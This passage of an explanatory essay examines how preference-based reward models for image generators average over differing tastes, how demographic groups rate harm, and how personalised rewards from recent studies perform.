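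The comparison of famous paintings with AI pictures is weaker evidence. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. But the pictures had different prompts, and preference labels don't make scores comparable across prompts.

Generators tuned on these rewards showed similar effects. In about 64% of cases, a version of FLUX tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP made a picture for the unconventional prompt that showed the requested qualities no better than the ordinary picture did. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore had a more mixed effect. Its pictures for these prompts became more conventionally attractive, but they were about as likely as before to fit the prompt better than the ordinary ones did.

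Guo and colleagues accept that a generator should make attractive pictures by default, since most people want them, but argue that this default shouldn't override an explicit request. They point out that Google's Nano Banana can make both attractive and ugly pictures. Their argument seems right. Preference datasets probably contain few requests for ugly pictures, so developers need labels on those requests more than they need additional labellers.

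New prompts wouldn't correct for changes in taste over time. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a below-average score. Adding more Parisian labellers would not have changed that. A developer can't fix this by rewarding unpopular work, because most pictures that people reject don't become classics. A more realistic aim is to keep the generator able to make unpopular pictures on request.

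### Two groups and a flat average

In the public that is evenly divided over colour, one half might choose the warm picture nine times out of ten and the other half the cool one just as often. Separate rewards for the two halves would have gaps of +2.20 and −2.20, as in the earlier example of two groups with opposite tastes. But these groups are equal in size, so the average gap is zero, and so is the gap fitted to their pooled votes. Since $e^{0/\beta} = 1$ for any $\beta$, ideal tuning leaves the mix of colours unchanged.

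If the generator makes both kinds equally often, people get the kind they would have chosen half the time. With a separate reward for each group, ideal tuning at $\beta = 1$ gives each group 90% of its favoured kind, and the match rises to

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

At $\beta = 0.2$, almost every picture is the favoured kind and the match is close to 90%, the highest possible.

A small difference in group size also upsets the even split. If the group that likes warm colours makes up 55% of the public, 54% of the pooled votes go to warm pictures, and ideal tuning at $\beta = 0.2$ then produces 69% warm pictures.

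Sometimes averaging favours a compromise instead. Let $s$ measure how warm a picture is, and suppose the two groups' rewards are $-(s-1)^2$ and $-(s+1)^2$. The average is

$$-(s^2 + 1),$$

which is highest at $s = 0$, a neutral picture that is nobody's favourite. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of FLUX Krea objected to averaged preferences on these grounds. They tuned their generator to their own team's taste, and it followed the unconventional prompts better than the other versions of FLUX in the test.

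### Recruiting labellers by group

A developer who suspects that groups differ can recruit labellers from each of them. For HPDv3, 89% of the labellers were between 18 and 40, so the labels contain little information about older people's taste. The best evidence on group differences comes from judgements of harm rather than beauty. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited raters evenly from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The 637 raters who passed attention checks judged how harmful 1,000 pictures were, with 20 to 30 ratings for each picture.

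The groups differed only slightly on average. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because Rastogi and colleagues had favoured pictures that earlier raters had disagreed about.

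Combinations of characteristics sometimes mattered more than single ones. The study divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women as a whole and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. A pool balanced only by gender could therefore miss a difference that appears in a smaller group.

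In simulations, five-person panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 pictures that panels of everyone else would have passed. That is only 5% or 6% of the 450 pictures in the bias category, but a developer who never recruited those raters would probably miss the pictures they flagged.

Even when labellers are recruited widely, one group's objections can disappear in the overall mean. For harm, a developer could flag a picture whenever any group's average rating is high enough. A similar rule would not work for beauty, because rejecting every picture that some group finds dull would leave very few. Gender and ethnicity are also weak predictors of how an individual will judge a particular picture, since these probabilities are so close to 0.50.

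How a question is asked also matters when the raters are varied. *Just a strange pic* (2025) analyses comments by 637 raters on 1,000 pictures from the same source to examine how raters reinterpret the form's fixed safety categories. Recruiting more kinds of people may therefore also bring more interpretations of the same question.

### A reward for each person

Developers can also make the reward depend on the individual instead of grouping people. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures from about 200 people for *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, with 15 people rating each picture. Their reward model receives the picture, the prompt, the person's demographic details and a list of numbers that it learns for that person.

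To test it, they generated pictures from 18 prompts for six of these people. A language model proposed rewordings of each prompt, the generator made pictures from them, and the reward model selected the best over several rounds. Participants then chose between pictures without knowing how each had been made. The table shows the resulting scores, converted to win rates against pictures from the original prompt.

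| How the prompt was optimised | Score | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| For the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| For another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Not optimised | 1016 | – |
| For HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| For Q-Align, an automatic quality score | 922 | 37% |

Pictures made for the viewer's own taste would beat those made for someone else's about 54% of the time, so personalisation has a real but small benefit. Personalisation can't explain the larger gap between other people's taste and HPSv3, which probably reflects newer training pictures and better ratings. The generator's weights stayed the same throughout, so the result shows that the reward contains personal information but doesn't show that tuning the generator on it would work.

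Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, learn from pairwise choices. Their system scores each picture on 50 shared dimensions, which it derives from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, palette and mood. A person's reward is a weighted sum of those scores:

$$r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u^\top s(c,x), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u.$$

The weights $G$ are the same for everyone, and $b_u$ describes how person $u$'s weights differ from them. The system fits both to past choices using the Bradley–Terry rule, with a penalty on large values of $b_u$. To make a picture, it adjusts the starting noise to raise the person's reward and leaves the generator unchanged.

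Bai and colleagues' personalised method predicted 77.1% of held-out choices for Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 training pairs, compared with 69.3% when all users shared the same weights. This is some of the best evidence that people's tastes in pictures differ in stable ways. But Pick-a-Pic keeps the winning picture on screen for the next comparison, so the gain could be inflated if neighbouring comparisons were split between training and test data. Bai and colleagues also report a 63.0% win rate over the generator without personalisation.

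### Few labels again

Personal rewards bring back the shortage of labels, because each person has to supply their own. Suppose the public splits evenly between warm and cool colours, and two choices by the same person have a correlation $\rho$. After $m$ choices, the best linear estimate of how often someone would choose the warm picture gives their own record the weight

$$w = \frac{m}{m + (1-\rho)/\rho}$$

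and gives the rest of the weight to the public's average. At $\rho = 0.05$, the value used earlier for illustration, someone's own record gets a weight of 0.34 after ten choices and reaches one half only after 19. If they chose the warm picture eight times out of ten, the best estimate is about 60%, not 80%. The penalty on $b_u$ has much the same effect, since it keeps a person's weights close to everyone else's until there is enough evidence to move them.

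On pairs where people had opposite preferences, Maerten and colleagues' model predicted 61.4% of choices for people in its training data but only 55.2% for new people. Guessing would get 50%. For each new person, the model used 15 ratings to find the five most similar people in the training data. Over all pairs, it predicted 66.3% of new people's preferences, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, so most of what it could predict about a new person was taste that people share.

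*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) tries to get more information from each choice by having a vision-language model write out why the person might have preferred one picture. The model then uses these explanations to set criteria for judging new pictures. In the paper's benchmark, 75 users each ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four pictures. The explanations may help when someone has a consistent reason for their choices, but they can also turn a random click into a criterion for judging new pictures.

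People with unusual taste most need a personal reward, and the public's average is the worst starting point for them. A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by showing pairs that divided earlier users. A choice between a warm landscape and a cool one might reveal more about someone's taste than a choice between a normal hand and a deformed one, which reveals almost nothing.
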